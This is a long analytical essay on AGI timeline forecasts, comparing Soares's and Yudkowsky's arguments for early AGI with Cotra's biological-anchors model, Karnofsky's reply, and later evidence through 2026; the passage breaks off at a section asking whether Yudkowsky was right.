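| LessWrong users, 2020 | Human-level AGI | 2047 | About 63% |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 to 2052 | About 61% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | About 54% |
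| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2059 | Above 50% |

Soares's figure is the highest in the last column, twenty points above Carlsmith's 65%. Part of that gap may come from definitions, since Soares said his concept of dangerous AI was broader than Carlsmith's. People within the table's groups also disagreed widely. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace gave 10%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 25% and Ben Garfinkel 30%. The reviewers had no detailed case about timelines to respond to, because Carlsmith didn't argue for his figure in the report. He based it on his impression of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion.

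Two anonymous reviewers gave higher probabilities than Soares. One said 90%, and the other apparently said more than 99%, although the wording was ambiguous. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 2% and below 0.001%. Soares put it at 77% or more, Kokotajlo at 65%, and nobody else's overall estimate was above 30%. Soares's timeline was on the short side for this group but not extreme, while his expectation of what would happen after AGI arrived was much more unusual.

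How far Yudkowsky differed from Cotra depends on what he meant by "well before 2050." If he meant a median of 2040, he would have thought transformative AI roughly twice as likely by then as she did, since a straight line through her 2020 figures gives about a 27% chance. His median would also have matched the one from her aggressive assumptions. That would be a real disagreement, but a much smaller one than his scorn for her method suggests. By August 2022, her median had also moved to before 2050.

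## What reasons did Nate Soares give for expecting AGI soon?

Soares gave six reasons in September 2021, in his review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. He offered them to support a probability above 80% that AGI would arrive within about half a century, so they don't need to show that it was only a few years away, and most don't. Several are good reasons to think AGI could have been near. Only the first and third do much to show that it would probably come by 2070, and both depend on judgments that Carlsmith wasn't sure anyone could make.

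Carlsmith wrote his objections into the text of the review. Soares answered some of them quickly, and Bensinger summarised those answers for the published version, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Some objections have no reply in that version.

### The distance covered since 1970

Soares thought it plausible that AI had made more progress since 1970 than it still needed to reach AGI. He thought so even without accounting for the recent speed-up, or for a further one once AGI began to feel within reach.

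We can turn this into dates by assuming that AI keeps its average pace since 1970. If the field had covered exactly half the distance by 2021, it would finish by 2072. If it had covered two-thirds, it would finish around 2046. To finish by 2030, it would need to have covered 85% already. So the comparison fits Soares's high probability for 2070 quite well, but someone using it to argue for AGI within ten years would have to claim much more than he did, or count on a large acceleration.

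Carlsmith found the comparison intuitively appealing but was very uncertain about it, because a single very hard task could make it wrong. His example was brain emulation, or running a working copy of a brain on a computer. He wrote that neuroscience had made impressive progress for more than fifty years, yet researchers were plausibly still less than halfway there, at least in years of work. The brain is hard to understand, and copying it takes a lot of tedious data-gathering with limited instruments. Without any special optimism about machine learning, AI might turn out the same way. Bensinger recorded no reply.

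A more radical objection is that there may be no single distance to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (April 2021), drawing on what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that every improvement in AI is a step along a line that ends in general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the missing ingredient was common sense. Soares touched on this by including Winograd schemas in his list of tests that AI had passed.

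Researchers have tried to estimate what fraction of the way to human-level AI (HLAI) their own parts of the field have come. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted their answers into dates, again assuming a steady pace. Some of the answers came from the economist Robin Hanson, who informally asked about fifteen experts how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and the rest came from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

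| Who answered | Answers | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, all with at least 20 years in their subfield | About 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |

Soares was looking back fifty years, and the people with the longest experience of the field gave answers that implied the latest dates. That may not count against him, because if most of the progress was recent, the veterans were averaging it with many slow years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents did say that progress in their subfield was accelerating. Still, people in the field made the same kind of judgment as Soares and reached dates more than three centuries apart, so I wouldn't trust anyone's sense of the fraction very far, including his.

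### The barriers that fell

Soares wrote that fifteen years earlier, everyone had said AGI was far off because there were particular things AI couldn't do. He listed basic image recognition, Go, the strategy video game StarCraft, Winograd schemas and simple programming. By 2021 AI could do nearly all of them. He thought that mostly "intangibles" remained between AI and AGI, and he found that an uncomfortable position.

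Carlsmith wondered whether this was hindsight. He questioned whether Soares would have said, before AI mastered Go and image recognition, that those had to come first. People could have argued for decades that they knew of no specific obstacle to automating either one.

At least one researcher did name vision in advance. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) discusses a post that Andrej Karpathy wrote on his blog in October 2012, arguing that computer vision was still a very long way from human understanding. Karpathy used a photograph of Barack Obama pressing his toe on a scale while a colleague weighs himself, and challenged readers to list all the knowledge a computer would need to understand the scene as a person does. That is a much harder task than the basic image recognition on Soares's list. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that people had given Go as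 an example of what you'd see before the end. So Soares wasn't inventing the old barriers, though "everyone" was an exaggeration.

Carlsmith also suspected that a selection effect influences which barriers people can name. As AI improves, researchers have more reason to build concrete tests of what it still can't do. An ability that is far out of reach may therefore seem intangible only because no one has built a test for it yet. In 2017, Yudkowsky had described a different selection effect, in which the first impressive tasks AI manages tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. If he was right, a list of barriers AI has already overcome makes the remaining ones look easier than they are.

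People also did many things in 2021 that AI couldn't. Carlsmith expected Soares to answer that AI would master most of them together, just before AGI. But Soares hadn't given the argument about how AI develops that this answer would need. In Cotra's model, by contrast, AI learns short tasks much earlier than long ones.

Progress since then has been closer to what Cotra's model would suggest, at least in software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that this length has grown exponentially since 2019. METR found similar growth in other kinds of work, but from very different starting points, and it expects the lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.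 Such large differences are evidence against the idea that most human abilities will arrive together.

Soares's reply mainly described how the mood among researchers had changed. In 2009, he said, you could find people who scoffed that AI couldn't even do some particular thing and so must be far from general intelligence. Around 2014, people at conferences started to get nervous and tried to avoid the question when pressed about what AI wouldn't be able to do in a few years. He took this to mean that they didn't know.

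I think that's a fair reading of their behaviour, and it removes one argument for long timelines. But a lot could still be missing even if experts don't know what it is. Soares accepted this, saying that none of his reasons meant AGI was definitely around the corner, only that he couldn't complain if one or two more key insights made the rest follow very quickly.

### How a technology looks before it arrives

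Soares's third reason drew on the stories of the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi, which Yudkowsky had used in 2017. He thought that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far off, but that when it is close they can't, and the world looks much as it did in 2021. He acknowledged that the world might look the same when a technology is only "a little far", but he thought AI had left the "very far" stage a few years earlier.

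An example with invented numbers shows how much this should change a forecast. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that AGI is less than ten years away, 40% that it is ten to fifty years away, and 40% that it is further off. Suppose also that experts would fail to name a specific hurdle 80% of the time if AGI were within fifty years, but only 20% of the time if it were further off. Learning that they can't name one should raise your estimate for AGI within fifty years from 60% to about 86%, but your estimate for AGI within ten years only from 20% to about 29%. This kind of argument can therefore change someone's forecast for 2070 a lot while hardly changing their forecast for 2030.

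Carlsmith objected to the assumption that experts would see the hurdles if they were there. Engineers understand very fast interstellar spacecraft well enough to say what fuel and materials one would need, but he thought people were "groping around" with AI, and he wouldn't trust them to recognise a hurdle. If so, experts would be about as likely to fail to name one whether AGI was near or far, so their failure shouldn't change either number in the example.

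He also thought people could name candidates once they settled on a route to AGI. If the route was to scale up existing machine learning, they could ask whether there would be enough computing power, data and training environments. He asked which hurdles AI had supposedly cleared in the preceding few years. Soares confirmed that he meant things like Go and image recognition, and more generally whatever the human brain does easily in half a second.

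That answer makes the claim clearer but narrower. A person takes half a second to recognise a face but may take months to plan a building. AI's success with quick perception is a reason to stop citing perception as an obstacle, but it doesn't show how hard such planning is.

### The "penultimate epistemic state"

Soares combined the second and third reasons by placing himself in the "penultimate epistemic state", in which he knew of no project that seemed right on the brink of AGI but wouldn't be all that shocked to learn of one. In the final epistemic state, he would know of such a project and think AGI imminent. He might not hear of one for ten or twenty years, or he might hear of one in two. If it took only two, he couldn't protest that certain other things should have happened first, because they already had.

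Carlsmith's view was close to Soares's. He wouldn't have been that shocked by AGI in five years, mostly because scaling up systems like GPT-3 might work. He thought two years was "pushing it", especially for a system that could easily build deadly nanotechnology. But he didn't see why Go and image recognition should have been required for AGI when the many tasks that AI still couldn't do were not.

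Soares answered with an example of a good reason to think AGI wasn't close. At one time, AI could search a few moves deeper into a game than a person could but couldn't usefully break a visual scene into shapes and edges. He didn't feel that any remaining hurdle was comparable, one he should expect to see overcome many years before AGI. He then conceded that he had exaggerated slightly. He would be willing to say of certain kinds of theorem proving that "this comes just before the end".

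This fourth reason supports only the claim that AGI might have come soon, because a person can be unsurprised by something they consider unlikely. Few people are shocked to roll a double six, for example, though the chance is 1 in 36. Soares also presented this reason as a summary of the previous two, so it adds no independent evidence that AGI would come soon.

"Penultimate" also gives the order of the stages but not their lengths. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that, after AlphaGo, people would probably stay in their current state of knowledge until very near the end. By that account, the stage was at least four years old when Soares described it, and it was still going on four years later. Soares and Yudkowsky co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI. They and their colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than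 any human within a year or two, and would have been "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The near end of the window was still about two years ahead, while the far end had become somewhat firmer.

### Computation and past surprises

Soares's fifth reason was that forecasts based on computation, like Cotra's, were conservative. He didn't expect human-level intelligence to need as much computation as a human brain, and he thought new insights had a decent chance of mattering a lot over fifty years. Carlsmith replied only to the second point, noting that Cotra had already adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Bensinger recorded no answer to this. To show that Cotra's date was still too late, Soares would have needed to argue that her adjustment was too small. The need for new insights can also delay AGI, because cheaper computation won't be enough if AGI depends on an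 idea that nobody has had.

Soares's sixth reason was based on how often AI progress had surprised him. He had tried to adjust his expectations until fast progress surprised him about as often as slow progress did, and this led him to expect a lot of progress. Carlsmith was broadly sympathetic.

This is sound practice for any forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction, and Cotra provided an example in 2026. That January, when the best model METR had measured could handle software tasks of about five hours, she guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). The measurement of the new model was very noisy, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours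 at least some of the time. Later that year she revisited a forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had thought this forecast had clearly failed too, but in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) she found the case more ambiguous.

If you correct for having been surprised by fast progress, you will expect faster progress than you used to, but you still need to estimate how much more is needed for AGI. The correction can also point toward slower progress, depending on whose forecasts you correct. It would have done so for Yudkowsky, whose early dates for AGI all passed without it.

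Soares left the well-known argument that AI tools will speed up AI research as AGI gets close off the list because he didn't find it very compelling. This interested Carlsmith, since the idea was important in some of the models that Open Philanthropy and its advisers were studying. Soares replied that once AI could contribute significantly to AI progress, the endgame would already have begun. This feedback might determine whether the endgame lasted three months or three years, but he thought survival depended much more on how well prepared people were when it started. He treated the feedback as affecting takeoff speed, with little effect on when AGI would arrive.

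### Is good programming "a hair's breadth" from AGI?

Soares expected someone to object to his second reason by saying that AI still couldn't do "Actually Good" programming or theorem proving. He answered that good versions of both were already "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". This answer and his concession to Carlsmith are the closest the review comes to predicting which abilities AI would gain last. AI systems now do both well, so the prediction can be checked.

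Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (software engineering) estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, public models could succeed half the time at certain easy-to-check programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. This assumed a good set-up and a budget similar to what a person would cost. One piece of evidence was a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run, which Anthropic's model Claude had written almost entirely by itself. The tasks that models could complete nine times out of ten were much shorter.

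On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI also helped that month to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and to settle many conjectures in combinatorics.

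Other people had expected results like these to come close to the end. Josh Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had earlier named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that twenty years earlier, he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions that includes Riemann.

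If Soares was right about how close these abilities are to AGI, then AGI should follow within a few years at most, and anyone who accepted his model in 2021 should now expect it very soon. Some people expect something similar for other reasons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, forecast superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI to build better AI. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

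The alternative is that good programming and theorem proving are less closely tied to general intelligence than Soares thought. A computer can often check the work in both fields. Developers can run a program against tests, or a proof through Lean, and give a model automatic feedback on an enormous number of attempts. Most jobs aren't like that. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

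Although Patel had short timelines, he called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Robert Wiblin listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure this gap include having AIs manage a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Snider noted that AI had become superhuman at research before it achieved broad autonomy in the real world, even though the laboratories were training their models for both.

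If this second account is correct, Carlsmith was right to expect abilities to arrive piecemeal, and Soares's second reason is much weaker, because the two abilities Soares had placed nearest the end arrived while others were still missing. Cotra thought that in early 2026 AI researchers were still better than AI at "research judgment", "creativity" and other "ephemeral skills". Those are intangibles again, five years later, after AI had cleared the last concrete barriers on Soares's list. This doesn't mean that AGI is far away. AI went from simple programming to month-long projects in about five years, which supports his sixth reason whether or not his second holds.

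A proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count as "good" theorem proving. A defender of Soares could argue that AI doesn't yet have the "good" versions of these capabilities, since VentureBeat reported that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, and Soares never specified which kinds of theorem proving he had in mind. But Aaronson complained about sceptics who name a feat that would change their minds and then pick another when AI achieves it. Someone who defended the "hair's breadth" claim by raising the standard for "good" would also be changing the test after AI had passed it.

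I think Soares's claim was too strong about abilities, because systems that program and prove theorems very well still have obvious gaps elsewhere. It is harder to say whether he was also wrong about timing, because he didn't specify how many years he meant by "a hair's breadth", and the Riemann proof was only weeks old at the end of 2026. The phrase would look prescient if AGI arrived by 2028, and would be hard to defend if AGI still hadn't arrived by 2040.

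## Why did Yudkowsky think Open Philanthropy's forecast of about 2050 was too late?

Soares wrote only a few sentences about forecasts like Cotra's, but Yudkowsky attacked hers at length in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He claimed that estimates of computation taken from biology are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He also claimed that it would arrive sooner than Cotra expected. Nearly all of his arguments support the first claim, but by 2026 the second looked stronger.

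### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods, then worked out when someone could pay for it. When she posted the draft, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". The round figures here come from Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review.

Cotra started with an estimate of the brain's computation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on about one signal per second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, the total is 10^15 FLOP per second. After comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, Cotra assumed that an AI would need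 about ten times as much computation as the brain, so she used 10^16.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, because training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, over an enormous number of examples. Cotra assumed that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. She then used trends from earlier models to estimate how much training it would need. That amount depends on the "horizon", which is how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that is learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, ranging from minutes to years, and each step up multiplied the computation needed for training by about a thousand.

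She also tried three quite different ways of estimating the training cost. She called the six estimates anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it counts | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
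| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds a person takes to grow up. The result is only about ten times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which is one reason to doubt this anchor. The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^20 animals and by 10^5 FLOP per second per animal, which treats every animal as a tiny worm. The weights on the six anchors add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

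In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so training with the middle figure of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars. To turn that cost into a date, Cotra estimated how fast it would fall and how fast budgets would grow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025 and the budget to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1% of GDP.

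If algorithms also halve the cost every two and a half years, the two trends together cut it sixteenfold by 2025, to $625 trillion. That is 625,000 times the $1 billion budget, a gap of about 19 doublings. The gap then shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year, 0.8 from the falling cost and 0.5 from the growing budget. The budget matches the cost about 15 years later, around 2040, when both are roughly $170 billion.

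Cotra's own median was about a decade later than this simple example suggests. She assumed limits on spending, put a quarter of her weight on the two anchors that required the most compute, and allowed for the possibility that all six were too low. These choices produced the wide spread of dates given earlier, from a 10% chance by 2031 to almost 80% by 2100.

In the example, a training cost ten times higher delays the date by only about two and a half years, because everything else is growing exponentially. So a strange anchor shifts the forecast less than you might expect, while a wrong growth rate can shift it a lot. When Alexander replaced several of Cotra's weights and rates with his own, some favouring an earlier date and some a later one, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

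### Why Yudkowsky thought the method couldn't give a date

Yudkowsky thought the date of AGI depended on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to plot on a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and he thought people knew almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the computing power required for AGI falls while the available amount rises, so there should eventually be enough, but you can't tell when by plotting only the available amount.

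Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if you knew the law was true, you couldn't use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. He thought Cotra's starting point was just as unknown, and that averaging several guesses about it didn't help.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec studied the retina and estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they did in 2008, but AGI didn't follow. A researcher in 2020 could easily explain the mistake by saying that Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain and left out the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky replied that this was obvious only in hindsight. In 1988 a programmer wrote a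 chess program and ran it, and hardly anyone expected AI to need a huge training phase first. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec couldn't have known which correction to make, and that Cotra might be missing another one.

Christiano thought this was unfair to Moravec. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Christiano read Moravec as predicting that AI would transform the world sometime between about 2010 and 2030. If Christiano was right, Yudkowsky's best example of a failed forecast hadn't yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote the essay.

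Yudkowsky's second example was a calculation from around 2006. Somebody on the internet had added up the computation in the evolution of the human brain, got roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky recalled dismissing the number as absurdly high, because evolution searches blindly and anyone who learns something about designing minds should be able to do it with less computation. He hadn't foreseen that gradient descent would be the more efficient method, but he thought it was predictable that there would be one. He reckoned it had since cut the estimate by a factor of about ten billion.

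Yudkowsky expected AI methods to change again. Researchers look for the cheapest way to reach the next milestone, and thirty years is long enough for several big changes. Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, but he thought she was picturing people training the same kind of enormous network more efficiently. He expected the builders of AGI to use a different method, perhaps with a system that wasn't entirely a neural network. Her figures for parameters and training examples would then be for a system nobody was going to build.

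Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction would be silly because we know brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought a forecast based on computation would look just as silly if we knew how brains and future AIs use computation.

Karnofsky answered this well in his December 2021 reply. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. Computation did seem to have a record like that. The comparison with power shows that a forecast isn't justified just because brains and computers both use the resource it is based on, but it doesn't show that computation is as poor a guide as power.

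### Could 2006 methods have matched the AI of 2021?

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, then they reduced it by a factor of between 32 and 180 from 2006 to 2021, and Yudkowsky used a factor of about 50. He took this to mean that someone with only the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times as much computing power as that system did.

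That seems clearly false. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, because nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. With 50 times the computing power, the team could have averaged more than 5,000 models, but it wouldn't have been any closer to AlphaGo.

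In the essay's dialogue, a character called OpenPhil protests that the model fits the past very well. The character Eliezer asks how, but Yudkowsky leaves OpenPhil's answer blank, noting that he couldn't predict it.

Cotra answered in the comments that her estimate for a given year allowed for the invention of new methods. It was an estimate of how much computation a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, would end up buying if they started that year with a few years to work and as much money as they wanted. On that definition, she thought researchers could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

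This answers the objection as Yudkowsky stated it. It also makes the assumption much harder to check. We can test old programs on new computers, but we can only guess what a team in 2006 would have invented with unlimited money.

Carl Shulman, an Oxford researcher who also took part in the 2021 dialogues, defended the focus on computation in another comment. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find better methods by letting them run more experiments. He thought a forecaster should consider computation, labour and time, but give the most attention to computation because it had changed the most.

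Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whose work MIRI had described in its 2020 update, asked how this could be true when older methods clearly couldn't match AlphaGo or GPT-3 with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that more computation helps each method a lot up to some point and very little after that, and that a new method mainly raises that point. On this view, computing power can set the pace of progress even though each advance also needs a new idea, as long as researchers find the ideas soon after the hardware becomes available.

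Christiano had data from chess that supported both sides. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the actual winner, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But algorithms look much more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because running the old ones on bigger computers can't achieve it. Nobody has reached AGI, so the second comparison is more relevant to it, which favours Yudkowsky. Still, a forecaster might be able to predict how quickly algorithms improve without knowing what the next one will be.

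### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also found the date itself suspicious. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the joke that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years after the forecast. Cotra's 2020 forecast of about 2050 fit this pattern. Yudkowsky implied that her model had enough adjustable numbers to produce whatever date felt reasonable.

The evidence for the law is mixed. In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to AI Impacts' collection of past forecasts, and Matthew Barnett drew the line for Platt's law on a chart of them. Barnett at first thought the law held up quite well, but Astral Codex Ten reported that the trend line he fitted looked little like Platt's. When he left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called "super arbitrary", the fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years away. Moravec's forecast of 2010 and the inventor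 Ray Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of 2023 were each 22 years away when made. A commenter on the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thread recalled asking eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute for their medians in 2017. The answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034, only 17 years away.

Even if the law were exactly true, it wouldn't show that any particular forecast was wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who predicted in 2000 that it was thirty years away will have been right. Karnofsky similarly argued that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades if AGI was coming around the middle of the century, and an even better one if Yudkowsky was right to expect it sooner.

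The suspicion about adjustable numbers is harder to dismiss. In the comments on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalled that he had changed each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to the one he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that their intuitions came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. That is a respectable use of a model, but it means the date came largely from the person choosing the numbers.

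### The tension between Yudkowsky's two claims

The OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation at least gives a rough latest date for AGI, since people could build it by brute force if they found nothing better. Eliezer says no, because Cotra's brute-force method might not work at all, and he expects GPT-style models to level off. The character replies that if the method might fail, AGI could need more computation than Cotra estimated and might come after 2050, and he asks how Eliezer can also claim that 2050 is predictably too late.

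Eliezer admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now says that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he believes Open Philanthropy's dates are too late, based on his own model of the world. The two claims are consistent, but the second needs support from something other than the biological estimate.

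Yudkowsky gave few specific arguments that the forecast was too late. His most specific was that Cotra should think of two anchors, the computation of all evolution and the computation of a single brain. Building AGI with no knowledge of how minds work might take about as much computation as evolution did. As people learn more, the requirement moves towards that of a single brain, and gradient descent had already moved it a long way. Future discoveries should therefore make AGI require less computation than it seemed to in 2020. But he immediately called this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insisted on using biology. The argument also doesn't show how fast the requirement will fall, and he said he knew much less about when the next big change of method would come than about whether it would.

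Apart from that, he mostly relied on his impression that the air was "filling up with AI smoke", a reference to his fire alarm essay. The history he used against Cotra doesn't favour early dates either. As Alexander pointed out, Moravec had expected AI too soon, so Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra would err in the opposite direction. Even someone who accepted all of Yudkowsky's criticisms would have had little reason to expect AGI in 2035, though good reason to ignore the 2050 forecast.

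He later described the essay in much the same way in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said his message to Cotra was that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of Cotra's report. Karnofsky used it to put a rough limit on how late transformative AI would arrive, and didn't expect it to pinpoint the date. He reasoned that by the time a company could afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody would probably have built one, either that way or by a cheaper method that nobody had thought of in 2020. Cotra had made this argument in the report, so he thought it was wrong to accuse her of ignoring new methods.

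This reply depends on brute force being able to work, which was the real disagreement between the two men. Yudkowsky thought it probably couldn't, while Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT, with vastly more computation and decades of further improvements, probably could. Karnofsky also noted that deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he wouldn't have bet on another approach replacing it by 2040.

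If Karnofsky was right, though, his argument supports Yudkowsky's second claim, because somebody who thinks a date is a rough upper limit should expect the event to happen earlier. Cotra agreed that the possibility of methods that needed less computation made her estimates too late, but she thought other problems had the opposite effect. A company might be able to afford the computation before it had suitable training data, or before it had finished testing the model or satisfied regulators. She judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out and treated 2050 as a central estimate. Karnofsky put his own median later, at about 2060, partly because he thought such an extraordinary claim carried a burden of proof.

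Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how cautious a forecaster should be, and the calculation couldn't settle that. Karnofsky said he knew several people who had used the same report and had median forecasts of 15 years or less. He also said the report gave no reason to change your mind if you expected AGI soon on other grounds, which Yudkowsky could have accepted without changing his own forecast.

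In August 2022, less than a year after Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040. That was still later than the dates he had hinted at, but it removed much of their disagreement about timing.

### What the forecast got wrong

In early 2026, Alexander looked back at the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He drew on work by John Crox, who compared forecasts with measurements from 2020 to 2025. Crox mainly checked Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms applied to Cotra's version too.

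Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. They missed the trend towards longer training runs and badly underestimated progress in algorithms. They had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. Alexander combined these factors into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 370,000 and the second by about 20 billion.

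When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. In the earlier example, if you change only the algorithms, so that they become three times as efficient each year, the cost of training also meets the budget in about 2030 instead of 2040.

Cotra got her rate mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow task with a clear test. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main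 part of her model.

The anchors that people had mocked affected the forecast much less. Astral Codex Ten reported that the highest and lowest ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the forecast.

### Was Yudkowsky right?

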